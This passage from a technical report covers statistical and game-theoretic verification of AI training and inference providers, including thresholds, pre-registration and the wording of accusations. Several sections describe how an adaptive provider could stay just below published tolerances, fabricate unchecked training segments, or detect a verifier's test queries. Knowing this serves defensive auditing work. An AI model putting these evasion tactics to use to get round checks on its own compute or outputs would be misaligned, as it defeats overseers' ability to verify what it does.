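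Each cell is another test, though, so at a false-flag rate of 0.1% per cell, a verifier running all 960 checks would also accuse 62% of honest trainers. To avoid this, the verifier would have to raise the threshold to about 4.3. The trainer also has to record the values that pass between groups of layers, which increased training time by 11% to 36% for the two language models that Jin and colleagues tested.

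Choosing which cells to test based on the suspected attack can detect tampering more often than choosing them uniformly at random. In Jin and colleagues' calculations for an eight-billion-parameter model with a tenth of its training data poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks detects the poisoning 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the blocks that receive the data detects it 98% of the time.

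All these probabilities hold only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will check. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if the verifier reveals a fixed number of choices during training, the trainer can wait for the last one and then fabricate the remaining segments, knowing they won't be checked. They suggest deciding independently whether to check each segment, so that the trainer can't use past choices to predict future ones.

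### Choices that nobody counted

A correction works only if the verifier knows how many tests there were. Suppose a verifier looks through the 96,000 scores, notices a 4.5 in one layer, and reports a test of that layer alone. The p-value is about 3 in a million. But looking through all the scores amounts to running 96,000 tests, and if the scores are independent, 28% of honest trainers have at least one score that high.

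The uncounted tests can also be different versions of the same analysis. A verifier with five ways to measure distance between weights, three ways to group the layers and two rules for excluding failed re-runs has 30 versions of the test. If each has a 1% false positive rate and they are independent, 26% of honest trainers would fail at least one. Somewhat fewer would fail if the versions overlap. A verifier can raise the false positive rate this way without intending to cheat, for example by trying a second metric because the first looked "too noisy", when a clear result from the first would have ended the search. Stopping when the evidence looks strongest also raises the rate, unless the verifier uses a sequential test.

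The remedy is to register the test in advance. The written specification already fixes the score, α and the calibration set. Before seeing any scores from the party under test, the verifier adds to it the layers and intervals to test (or the random rule for choosing them), the method for combining results, the stopping rule, and what to do if a re-run fails. The verifier then deposits the document and the analysis code somewhere that records the date and doesn't allow changes. If the details must stay confidential for a while, the verifier need only publish a hash of the document, because anyone can later check that the revealed version matches it.

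Similarly, SciCheck's ledger stores every trainer's blueprint before training starts and records the verdict on each attempt, including failures. Without this record, a dishonest trainer could quietly resubmit after failing. A trainer who fabricated a tenth of each run would have a 72% chance of passing all ten checks at least once in three attempts. A ledger for verifiers would also need an entry for every registered test, including those that flagged nobody. Otherwise, a verifier could register 30 tests and report only one.

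A verifier can still explore the data beyond its registered tests. An unexpected pattern in one layer may be the audit's best lead, but the verifier should treat it as a hypothesis, register a test of that layer, and carry it out on new evidence. Other intervals from the same run are a poor substitute for a new run, because noise shared across the run could produce the same pattern in both the intervals that suggested the hypothesis and those used to test it.

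## Published, secret and randomised thresholds against a provider who adapts

Registering a test in advance stops the verifier from adjusting it to fit the scores, but a provider who reads the registration can tailor the tampering to the test. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that tampering raises a score by a fixed amount. A provider who knows the threshold can choose the amount, and the obvious choice is one that keeps the score just below the threshold. For example, invalid training records have passed proof-of-learning checks by staying within the tolerance.

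The harm from publishing a threshold depends on how much a provider can gain while staying below it. If the deviations that pass would save the provider almost nothing, the verifier can safely publish the threshold. Secrecy won't help if the provider can serve a much cheaper model and still pass, because the provider may never come near the threshold.

### How much a tight tolerance leaves to gain

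In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) measured what a provider could do undetected under published tolerances. Their system checks a model's calculations one operator (a single step, such as a matrix multiplication) at a time. They ran each model on 50 inputs, compared every operator's results across four types of GPU, and based each operator's tolerance on the largest differences. For transformers, the models behind most language systems, these tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than theoretical bounds on rounding error.

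They then simulated a provider who knew all the tolerances and tried to change the model's answer while keeping every operator within them. The table shows how often this worked. The ranges cover five groups of target answers, from those the model almost gave to those it was least likely to give.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured across GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
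| Measured, then loosened threefold | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Theoretical, assuming rounding errors partly cancel | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Theoretical worst case | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |

The failed attempts also show how close the provider came. For Qwen3-8B, under the measured tolerances, they closed on average at most 4% of the gap between the model's own answer and the target. This rose to 11% with the tolerances loosened threefold, 40% with the first theoretical bound and 98% with the worst-case bound. A provider therefore gains very little from knowing the measured tolerances.

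The zeros apply only to the attacks that Yao and colleagues tried. They made 1,250 attempts on each model under the measured tolerances but used only 250 inputs, so the 3/*n* rule excludes only success rates above roughly 1%. The system never raised a dispute in 1,000 honest runs, which excludes false-dispute rates above about 0.3%. An honest provider with a fifth type of GPU might still exceed a tolerance measured on four.

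Most cheating providers want to save money rather than change a particular answer. Yao and colleagues expect model swaps and undeclared quantisation to fall far outside even the theoretical bounds, so a provider who stays within the measured tolerances should save little. A verifier who sees only text cannot check as finely, so a provider may be able to save a good deal before the score changes much.

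### The classification game

When the remaining gain is large, the verifier can make the threshold unpredictable. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out how. In their game, an attacker chooses a deviation and a defender chooses a rule for flagging deviations. In this report's terms, the payoffs are:

- provider's payoff = gain from the deviation − penalty if flagged
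- verifier's payoff = −(provider's payoff) − cost of a false accusation × α × (1 − π)/π

As before, π is the prior. The provider keeps its gain from deviating even if it is flagged, as a company would if it had already saved the money. The penalty is the same for every size of deviation, and the verifier gains as much from catching a tamperer as the provider loses from the penalty. Honest parties don't act strategically, but noise makes some of them appear to have deviated.

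A fixed threshold is usually not part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change. Suppose the verifier flags deviations of four units or more. The provider deviates by three. The verifier then does better by lowering the threshold to three, so the provider moves to two, and so on. Once the threshold is low enough to remove all the gain, providers behave honestly and the test flags only honest providers, so the verifier wants to raise it again. The exception is when the penalty is so small that the provider takes the largest possible gain and accepts being flagged.

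The way out of this cycle is for the verifier to choose the threshold at random. The provider is indifferent between two deviations if the larger one's extra gain equals its extra expected penalty:

**rise in detection probability = extra gain / penalty**

Suppose each unit of deviation saves the provider $1,000 and the penalty is $6,000. To cancel the gain, the detection probability must rise by one sixth per unit. The verifier can achieve this by rolling a die and flagging any deviation at least as large as the number shown. A provider who deviates by three units gains $3,000 but has a 50% chance of paying $6,000, so the expected profit is zero, as it is for every other deviation up to six units. Under a fixed threshold of four, the same provider would make $3,000 with no risk. Neither policy can deter a seven-unit deviation, because it saves $7,000, which is more than the penalty.

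If noise often makes honest providers appear to deviate by a unit or two, setting the threshold by rolling a die numbered from one upwards would flag too many of them. In the next example, half of all providers tamper, and a false accusation harms the verifier ten times as much as catching a tamperer benefits it. The largest possible deviation is five units.

| Apparent deviation | Share of honest parties | Chance of a flag | Share of tamperers | Tamperer's expected profit |
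|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% | $1,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | 50% | $2,000 |
| 3 | 3% | 1/6 | 30% | $2,000 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 2/6 | 15% | $2,000 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 3/6 | 5% | $2,000 |

The verifier ignores deviations up to two units, because flagging them would accuse too many honest parties. From three units, the detection probability rises by a sixth at each step. The test flags 1.25% of honest parties and 12.5% of tamperers. Tamperers make $2,000 on average whichever of the top four deviations they choose.

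Where the verifier flags a deviation only some of the time, tamperers match the relative frequencies of honest deviations. Deviations of three, four and five units are each ten times as common among tamperers as among honest parties, so each has a likelihood ratio of 10. This is exactly the Bayes rule's cut-off for these losses and this prior, so flagging and not flagging are equally good for the verifier, who is therefore willing to choose at random. Because the ratios are equal, a five-unit deviation is no stronger evidence of tampering than a three-unit one. A higher score is usually stronger evidence when the tamperer doesn't adapt, but this can stop being true once tamperers respond to the test.

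Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the verifier loses nothing by considering only thresholds on the provider's gain. A verifier with several measurements should therefore weight each deviation by how much a cheating provider would gain from it, which a standard classifier may not do. The equilibrium mix of thresholds also gives the verifier the best guaranteed payoff, even if the provider behaves irrationally.

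The assumption that a caught provider keeps the gain fits poorly when the verifier can recover the money. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) allows any gain for an undetected deviation and any loss for a detected one. If a caught provider must return the savings and also pay $6,000, a deviation of *d* units breaks even at a detection probability of *d*/(*d* + 6). For three units, that is one third, compared with one half if the provider keeps the savings. The paper also covers verifiers who know only the probabilities of several possible motives for cheating.

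A detection curve gives the probability of flagging a provider at each observed deviation. The verifier can implement any such curve by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and flagging the provider if the curve's value at the observed deviation is at least that high. Roussillon and Loiseau show that the equilibrium strategy limits the verifier's loss in the worst case, so it remains a good choice even if the provider knows the curve and the verifier keeps only the random number secret.

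### When honest noise blurs the deviation

A tamperer in the classification game chooses the exact deviation the verifier will see, but in the running example noise is added to whatever the trainer does, so the trainer cannot be sure of landing just below the threshold.

Suppose the trainer can raise the score of every interval by any amount up to 6. Each point gains the trainer one unit, and the penalty is six units. The verifier re-runs one interval and publishes a threshold of 2.33.

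| Amount added to the score | Chance of a flag | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 9% | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 2.0 | 37% | −0.22 |

The tamperer does best by adding about 1.0, which keeps the average score 1.3 standard deviations below the threshold. The test has 37% power against a trainer who adds 2 but only 9% against one who adds 1.0. Raising the threshold to 3.09 protects honest trainers, but it also lets the tamperer add 0.76 more at the same 9% risk, and the tamperer's expected profit rises to 1.2.

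*Timely inspection and deterrence* counts a violation as deterred when its expected gain is below that of legal behaviour. Honest trainers also risk the penalty, with probability α, so the condition for deterrence is:

**gain from tampering < penalty × (power − α)**

This condition is hard to meet with one interval when the amount of tampering is small. At a threshold of 2.33, the first small addition to the score raises the chance of a flag by only 0.026 per point, so the penalty would have to be about 38 times the gain from one point. At a threshold of 3.09, it would have to be about 300 times that gain.

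More evidence reduces the penalty that the verifier needs. If the verifier combines 40 independent intervals and keeps α at 1%, the chance of a flag rises 6.3 times as fast, and a penalty of six units is enough. If the intervals have a correlation of 0.01, the verifier needs about 66 of them to get the same result.

Randomising the threshold doesn't help here. Suppose the verifier tosses a coin to choose between thresholds of 2.05 and 4.00, which together flag 1% of honest intervals. Power against a trainer who adds 2 to the score is then 25%, compared with 37% for a fixed threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no mixture with the same α can beat the single threshold, whatever amount the trainer adds. A random threshold is useful when a provider can control the score precisely, because it turns a sudden jump in detection into a gradual rise, but here noise in the score already makes the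 rise gradual.

Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, study the general case, in which the attacker chooses a distribution, at some cost, and the defender sees random samples from it. In equilibrium, the defender can use a likelihood-ratio test that compares honest behaviour with the attacker's whole mixture of strategies. If the contract fixes α, the defender uses a single test, though the attacker may still randomise.

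They also prove that, under certain conditions, an attacker facing a large sample settles on the cheapest deviation, and the verifier's errors then shrink as fast as if the verifier had known the deviation in advance. The conditions fail when a slightly more expensive deviation is much harder to detect. In one simulation, honest behaviour was a fair coin, and the attacker could use any coin with a 60% to 90% chance of heads, the 90% coin being cheapest. The verifier would need about 3.5 times as many tosses as a calculation based on the 90% coin predicts, because errors fell more slowly. A verifier who plans an audit around a provider's cheapest substitute could likewise collect too few samples.

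An ROC curve measured on fixed substitutes therefore probably overstates power. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) calculates ROC curves for an attacker who can alter the evidence but incurs a penalty for doing so. A detector that allows for this alteration does worse than one facing no attacker, but better than one that ignores it. If the detector ignores it, power falls to zero as the penalty disappears, and the ROC curve approaches the no-attacker curve as the penalty becomes very large.

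### Random alarms in a plutonium plant

Nuclear regulators considered random thresholds in the 1970s. *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting* (Siri, Ruderman and Dresher, 1978), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, models a small plutonium plant whose inventory has a measurement error of 300 grams. A thief chooses how much to take, up to 3 kilograms. The plant then decides whether to sound an alarm and how much material to search for.

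| | Best fixed threshold | Random threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the thief takes nothing | 37% | 62% |
| Average amount taken | 539 g | 131 g |
| Reported false-alarm rate | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Plant's expected loss, in the model's units | 24.8 | 12.2 |

The random threshold halves the plant's loss, but the reported false-alarm rate looks too low. In nearly a quarter of the draws, the threshold is zero or below, so the alarm would sound at least half the time even when nothing is missing. Those draws alone bring the overall false-alarm rate to about 12%, and including the rest of the listed thresholds brings it to about 20%. A 20% rate might be tolerable for a stocktake at a plutonium plant, but not for accusing companies of fraud.

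Hiding the threshold may not account for all of the improvement, because the random policy also pairs each threshold with its own search effort, while the fixed policy allows only one level of search after an alarm. The results also come from one generic plant and depend on rough cost estimates, such as the penalty for misjudging how much is missing.

Siri and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the threshold from the thief. The regulator could set it before the inventory and keep it secret, or decide whether to sound the alarm after seeing the result. They prefer the second, because the thief can't obtain a threshold that doesn't exist yet. They also say that the legal consequences of a variable threshold need investigation.

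### Announcing the inspection rule

The drawback of secrecy is that a provider can't be deterred by a rule it doesn't know about. *Decision procedures for safeguards systems* (1990) shows that the inspected party behaves legally if the inspector announces the procedure and is bound by it, but breaks the agreement with some positive probability in equilibrium if the inspector doesn't announce it.

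The difference comes from the inspector's incentives. If everyone behaved honestly, an inspector without a commitment would stop inspecting to save effort, and cheating would become profitable again. An inspector who has committed to a rule has to keep inspecting. In the die example, the provider is indifferent when the detection probability rises by a sixth per unit of deviation. If the verifier commits to a rise of a fifth, each unit costs the provider $200 on average, so honesty is strictly better.

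Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and treats inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of visits and announces a random schedule. The inspected party can see each visit as it happens and behaves legally while visits remain, but nothing deters it after the last one.

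Suppose a training run has ten stages, and the trainer wants to tamper with one of them. The trainer gains one unit by succeeding and loses six if caught, and a check always detects tampering. The table gives the trainer's highest expected profit. The middle column uses von Stengel's formula.

| Number of checks | Published list of stages | Random, and the trainer sees each check | Random, chosen after the trainer commits to the whole run |
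|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0 (honesty is best) |

With one visible check, the verifier does best by checking each of the first nine stages with probability 1/16 and the last with probability 7/16. The trainer can still wait for the check and tamper afterwards, which is possible 9/16 of the time. Waiting doesn't help if the verifier chooses which stages to check after the trainer has committed to the results. Two checks are then enough to make tampering unprofitable, even though the trainer knows the number of checks and the rule for choosing them.

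### Choosing between four policies

| Policy | What a provider who adapts can gain | Effect of a leak | Can an accused party check the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, fixed threshold | Whatever is available below the threshold | None | Yes |
| Secret, fixed threshold | Less at first, more as verdicts reveal the threshold | Same as publishing, but the verifier may not know | Only after disclosure |
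| Threshold drawn afresh for each audit | About the same from several sizes of deviation | Serious only if the draw leaks before the provider acts | Yes, if the verifier committed to the draw |
| Published threshold, random choice of what to check | Whatever is available below the threshold, plus a gamble on unchecked work | Serious only if the choice leaks before the provider commits | Yes, if the verifier committed to the choice |

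A secret threshold loses its value over time, because the provider learns something about it from every verdict, and employees or former customers may reveal it. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a similar leak, in which a defender gains a second measurement and the attacker later finds out about it. The defender's payoff rises at first, but most of the improvement disappears once both sides know about the measurement. The defender does worst when the attacker has found out but the defender still assumes the measurement is secret.

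Secrecy also makes an accusation harder to defend, because the provider can't check whether the verifier chose the threshold before or after seeing the provider's score. The verifier can solve this by publishing a hash of the threshold in advance, but once it reveals the threshold to justify an accusation, every other provider knows it too.

Drawing a fresh threshold each time avoids much of the leakage problem and can make several sizes of deviation equally unattractive. But it also gives different verdicts for the same conduct. In the five-unit example, if noise makes three honest providers each appear to deviate by four units, the test flags one of them on average. The average false-accusation rate is 1.25%, but it is 5% for honest providers who get the strictest threshold.

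The usual reply is that everyone faced the same odds, and that outsiders can audit the draw. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable probabilities. A verifier can get the same effect with numbers:

1. The verifier publishes the possible thresholds and their probabilities, along with a hash of a secret random number.
2. The provider commits to its results and then supplies a random number of its own.
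3. The verifier reveals the secret number, and a published formula combines the two numbers to pick the threshold.

If at least one side chose its number at random, neither can bias the result, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The parties also need a rule for what happens if the verifier refuses to reveal its number after seeing an unwelcome outcome.

This procedure rules out favouritism, but a flagged provider can still object that the same score would have passed under another draw. That objection is hard to answer when the verdict could end a business. Randomly choosing what to check is easier to justify, because everybody faces the same standard and only the scrutiny is left to chance, as in random tax inspections.

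The fourth policy is therefore the best of these for accusations. The verifier should publish a threshold that leaves the provider little to gain, choose what to check after the provider has committed, and collect enough evidence for the penalty to outweigh the remaining gain. Random thresholds are more suitable for deciding which providers to investigate further. If tampering is spread thinly over a run, the verifier should apply the published threshold to a cumulative score.

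### The prior depends on the policy

The Bayes rule takes the prior probability of tampering as given, but providers decide whether to tamper partly based on the test. In the plutonium model, the probability of theft is 63% with the best fixed threshold and 38% with the random one, although the plant and the thief are the same. The share of alarms that follow a theft also falls, from about 96% with the fixed threshold to about 55% with the random one, using the 20% false-alarm rate for the latter.

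The same thing can happen in the running example. If a tenth of intervals are tampered with and tampering adds 2, a flag at 2.33 has an 80% chance of being correct. If announcing the test cuts the share of tampered intervals to 1%, and the remaining tamperers add only 1 so that they are flagged less often, that chance drops to about 8%, and it would be zero if the announcement deterred everyone.

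A verifier therefore can't apply a prior from audits of an unmonitored market, like those of the shadow services and relays, to providers who know checks are coming. The verifier also shouldn't conclude from a low flag rate that the test was unnecessary, since the test may be keeping the rate low.

Raising the threshold as the prior probability of tampering falls can undo the deterrence. With a cost ratio of 20, the Bayes threshold rises from 3.6 to 4.8 when the prior drops from 10% to 1%. A trainer who faces a penalty of six units and adapts to the new threshold can raise the expected profit from 1.7 units to 2.9, which encourages tampering and pushes the prior back up. To avoid this cycle, the verifier has to choose the threshold based on how trainers will respond to it, and commit to keeping it after tampering becomes rare.

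## From a failed test to an accusation

A verifier who keeps testing will eventually flag somebody, and customers who read that a provider "failed an audit" may conclude that it swapped the model and lied about it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Innocent explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| The output differs from the reference | A valid test against a calibrated reference | Chance, a permitted configuration, or a fault in the reference |
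| The party broke the agreed specification | A written specification, and a test that rejects every configuration it permits | A bug or a wrong setting |
| The party used a particular substitute | A much closer match with that substitute than with the agreed model or other candidates | A similar model that the verifier didn't consider, or a swap by the party's own supplier |
| The party meant to deceive | Evidence of what people knew, such as internal messages or their conduct after a warning | None, if the evidence is sound |

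Each claim can be true while the ones below it are false. A provider who serves the right model at the wrong temperature has broken the specification without substituting another model. A reseller may not know that its supplier has switched models.

Tests of outputs can support the first three claims, but they rarely show intent. One exception is when a service uses the genuine model for recognisable test questions and a cheaper one for everything else. As Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) point out in *TOPLOC*, providers can easily spot the special queries that some identity tests rely on. An ordinary bug is unlikely to sort requests this way, although stored answers to common questions could have a similar effect.

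### Faults that looked like cheating

In September 2025, Anthropic investigated complaints that some of its Claude models had become worse. *Model output quality* (2025), its incident log, records that it found the root causes, deployed fixes and closed the case on 17 September. Karvonen and colleagues describe one bug that went undetected for weeks and kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens. English prompts sometimes produced Thai or Chinese characters, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

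A customer might expect the same symptoms from a cheaper model. A verifier with a reference copy would have been right to report a difference, and probably a breach, since customers hadn't agreed to faulty sampling. But by Anthropic's account, an accusation of deliberate substitution would have been false.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies serve them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each vendor 4,000 requests. It measures how closely the vendor's model agrees with the official service on when to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine, and how many of the vendor's tool calls have the correct format.

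For one version of K2, repeated runs of the official service averaged 84% on the agreement score and never fell below 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. In November 2025, Groq failed with 69.5% and Nebius with 50.6%, while the other ten outside vendors passed. Five vendors made no errors in the format of their tool calls, but at four others only 72% to 73% of calls were valid. The open-source serving packages SGLang and vLLM scored 73% and 76% on the same measure. The four vendors may simply have been running standard software, though the scores aren't enough to confirm that.

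vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a faithful copy can fail. An engineer ran the published model in vLLM and got 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from the official service. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that tells the model to start its reply, because the model's files hadn't declared it explicitly.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the model's template pasted the list's code into the prompt.
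- vLLM's parser rejected tool calls with unfamiliar labels. The official service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them.

Moonshot corrected the first two faults by changing the files it had published with the model. Successful calls then rose to 1,007, and the agreement score reached 83.6%, above Moonshot's cut-off. The remaining errors included calls to tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service blocks these with a component that vLLM lacked.

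A vendor could therefore have served the exact published files and still made only a sixth as many successful calls as Moonshot's official service. Whether that breaks the agreement depends on whether the vendor promised to serve the published model or to match the official service's behaviour.

In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traces many of the anomalous benchmark scores that users reported to misused sampling settings. The company responded by helping to fix the open-source packages, giving vendors early access to new models and planning a public leaderboard. These are sensible remedies for engineering faults, and they don't require Moonshot to decide whether any low-scoring vendor was also cutting costs on purpose.

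### How to word a finding

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, who found that nearly half of the shadow endpoints they tested failed an identity check, set themselves a rule for describing such results:

- A difference in accuracy, speed or text means that the service doesn't reproduce the official one on that measure. It doesn't identify the cause or the model in use.
- They report evidence "consistent with model substitution" only when the answers match a specific other model. Even then, the match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.
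- They use "deceptive model claim" only when a service sells one model and its answers match another. The term describes this mismatch and doesn't establish intent.

The rule matters for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the identity check at all three services even though its medical accuracy there was much lower. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the genuine model with less reasoning to save money. The evidence supports a claim that the services' results differed from those expected of the model, but not that the services substituted another model.

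Their term "deceptive" undermines the rule, because most readers will take it to imply intent regardless of the definition. "Mismatched model claim" would be a safer description of the same evidence.

*the name is not the model*, a study of services that behave differently under the same model name, is more careful. It presents its result as proof that the problem exists, based on one model name, one routing service, one period and a sample of 100. It also leaves open whether the model's weights differed and considers different prompts or policies more likely.

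### Two public accusations

On 1 January 2026, the head of the South Korean start-up Sionic AI publicly accused a competitor, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, a small group of parameters that help keep a model's internal values in a stable range.

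Upstage replied the next day with a live-streamed public session. Digital Today reports that the company showed its training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. Its chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion, because independent models also score highly on this measure. On 3 January the accuser apologised and said he had gone public "before conducting further internal and cross-verification".

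The similarity measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. Training usually starts LayerNorm weights at 1, so they tend to stay positive and close in value, and any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Two unrelated lists with the same average, each with a standard deviation of 18% of that average, have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.18²), or 97%, but a correlation of zero, because correlation ignores the shared average.

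A calibration set of unrelated models would have exposed the problem. *solar vs glm*, an analysis posted on GitHub, later made such a comparison. It found a correlation of about 1.0 for a model known to derive from GLM and about 0.02 for an independent one, and concluded that LayerNorm weights alone aren't enough to decide the question.

Upstage's chief executive also argued that because the disputed weights make up only 0.0004% of the model, the other 99.9996% must be completely different. That doesn't follow, because comparing a small part of the model provides no information about the rest. The training records were much better evidence, and letting an outsider re-run randomly chosen intervals of the training would have been better still.

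The other accusation concerned Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to models from several companies. In a thread on its forum, *Are You Getting the Model You Paid For?*, users suspected it of quietly downgrading models, partly because a model gave the wrong name when asked what it was. One user then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 the same question through Anthropic's own service, and it answered that it was Sonnet 3.5. Cursor denied serving different models, and a user apologised for adding to the confusion.

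The direct query was a control on a service known to be genuine. If the genuine model often gives the wrong name too, the likelihood ratio of a wrong name is close to 1. The control removed the evidence against Cursor, though it didn't prove that Cursor was honest. Both accusers could have run their controls before going public.

### Confirming a flag in stages

A verifier can avoid most of these mistakes by increasing the consequences only as the evidence improves:

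1. **Flag.** The registered test exceeds its threshold. The verifier saves the raw evidence, publishes a hash of it, and makes no public claim.
2. **Fresh data.** The verifier repeats the test on a new run, or on new requests sent at another time. This guards against chance and against a temporary fault.
3. **Matched hardware.** The verifier repeats the comparison with the party's type of GPU, software version and settings, and judges the score against new honest runs on the same set-up.
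4. **The party's answer.** The verifier shares the evidence and asks for logs, settings and an explanation by a fixed date.
5. **Independent adjudication.** Someone with no stake in the result repeats the decisive comparison, preferably with a separate calibration set.
6. **Public claim or penalty.** The verifier claims only what the evidence supports.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues didn't contact the shadow services during their audit because a warning could have changed how the services behaved. A verifier can reduce this risk by collecting the fresh data and the matched re-runs before asking for an answer.

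Customers who are only choosing a supplier can act on weaker evidence than an accusation requires. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend avoiding a service that fails any one of four checks, two of which test the model's identity and the distribution of its answers. In their trial with known endpoints, these two checks wrongly flagged honest services 3% and 4.67% of the time. If the errors are independent, an honest service would fail at least one of the two checks 7.5% of the time and both 0.14% of the time. A 7.5% chance of losing a customer may be tolerable for an honest service, but the same chance of being publicly accused would not be.

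### Why two stages at 1% may not give 0.01%

The probability that an honest party fails two stages is:

P(fails both) = P(fails the first) × P(fails the second, given that it failed the first)

If each stage has a false-accusation rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the chance that an honest provider fails both is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. But if the first failure came from a fault that both stages share, the chance of failing the second is much higher than 1%.

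In the running example, suppose again that the agreement permits a GPU that raises honest scores by 0.2, but the calibration set doesn't include it. The verifier averages the scores of some intervals, then repeats the test on new intervals with the same calibration. The table assumes that the scores are otherwise independent.

| Intervals in each stage | Honest trainers who fail both, GPU in calibration set | Honest trainers who fail one given stage, GPU left out | Honest trainers who fail both, GPU left out |
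|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.01% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 37% | 14% |
| 400 | 0.01% | 95% | 91% |

Suppose one honest trainer in 20 uses the omitted GPU. With 100 intervals in each stage, about 0.7% of all honest trainers fail both stages, which is 70 times the stated rate. If the second stage is instead calibrated on honest runs from the trainer's own type of GPU, this falls to about 0.03%. Changing the calibration therefore helps far more than repeating the test.

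Repeating a test can't remove a fault that every repeat shares. If there is a 0.5% chance that the calibration is wrong enough to fail every honest party, even ten stages with that calibration leave a false-accusation rate of at least 0.5%. Different methods can share a fault too. An added system prompt can mislead any text-based test, as *AgentProv* points out, so two such tests may fail together.

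Extra stages also let more tamperers escape. If two independent stages each catch 95% of tamperers, only about 90% are caught by both, so each stage needs enough data to have high power.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

TAO, the system of Yao and colleagues that checks each operation in a model against a published tolerance, includes a procedure for settling disputes:

1. The model's owner commits to the weights, the list of operations and the tolerances.
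2. The provider runs a job and commits to its input and output. If nobody objects within a set time, the result becomes final and the provider gets paid.
3. A challenger who re-runs the job and finds a difference beyond the tolerance can open a dispute. A coordinator then freezes the provider's deposit.
4. The provider divides the operations into consecutive blocks and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger re-runs the blocks and picks the first whose output is outside the tolerance. This choice accepts all the earlier blocks, so both sides agree on the input to the disputed one.
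5. The parties divide that block again, and continue until one operation remains. Anyone who misses a deadline loses the round.
6. If the provider's result for that operation is outside the theoretical limit on rounding error, the provider loses. If it is inside, a committee re-runs the operation and votes on whether the result is within the tighter, measured tolerance.

With 1,000 operations and ten blocks per round, three rounds are enough. Yao and colleagues tested four models with two blocks per round, which took 11 to 13 rounds. In a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of a normal run.

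The committee protects the provider from a dishonest challenger, but it applies the same measured tolerances as the challenger, so it doesn't protect the provider from a bad calibration. An honest provider with an unusual GPU could fail both the challenger's test and the committee's. A result outside the theoretical limit is stronger evidence of tampering, because that limit comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic and not from a sample of GPUs.

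TAO's procedure can establish a breach but not intent. The parties can still agree in advance that a breach alone triggers a penalty, as many contracts do for late delivery. Yao and colleagues set the penalty using the deterrence condition from the previous section, so it must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between the probability of a penalty for a cheated job and that for an honest job. If cheating saves $10 a job and a cheated job has a 5% chance of a penalty, the penalty must exceed $200 even if honest jobs are never penalized.

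| Honest jobs penalised | Penalty must exceed | Expected loss on each honest job at that penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $0 |
| 1% | $250 | $2.50 |
| 4% | $1,000 | $40 |

When false accusations are more frequent, honest providers are therefore wrongly accused more often and face larger penalties. TAO also discourages careless accusations by requiring challengers to pay a deposit, which they lose if the accusation fails. If it succeeds, they receive part of the provider's penalty.

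### Penalties without a hearing

In TOPLOC, by Ong and colleagues, a failed test leads more directly to a penalty. One provider answers a batch of prompts and sends a compact record of the model's largest internal activations. A second provider checks the record, up to 100 times faster than the first produced the answers. The first provider earns a reward if the batch passes and pays a penalty if it fails. The second provider can check a random sample of batches instead of all of them.

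Ong and colleagues report no false positives in tests of three models and thousands of generations. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 independent honest results with no flags would rule out false-positive rates above about 0.1%. At that rate, a network that checked 100,000 honest batches a day could still penalise up to 100 of them.

The process they illustrate has no stage for a reply or an appeal, and the checker may compete with the provider. This could be acceptable if the provider loses only one small payment. Before confiscating a large deposit or publishing the provider's name, the network should require a second check by someone else on matched hardware and let the provider respond.

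### What an accusation should disclose

Readers can't judge a flag without knowing how the verifier produced it. A usable accusation should include:

- **The specification.** This means the exact model, the permitted configurations and the dates of the test. For a service, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also recommend recording the full web address and the price tier.
- **The calibration data.** The verifier should state how many separate honest runs it used, on which hardware and software, and which runs it excluded and why.
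- **The number of tests.** This should cover every party, score and version of the analysis, including those that found nothing.
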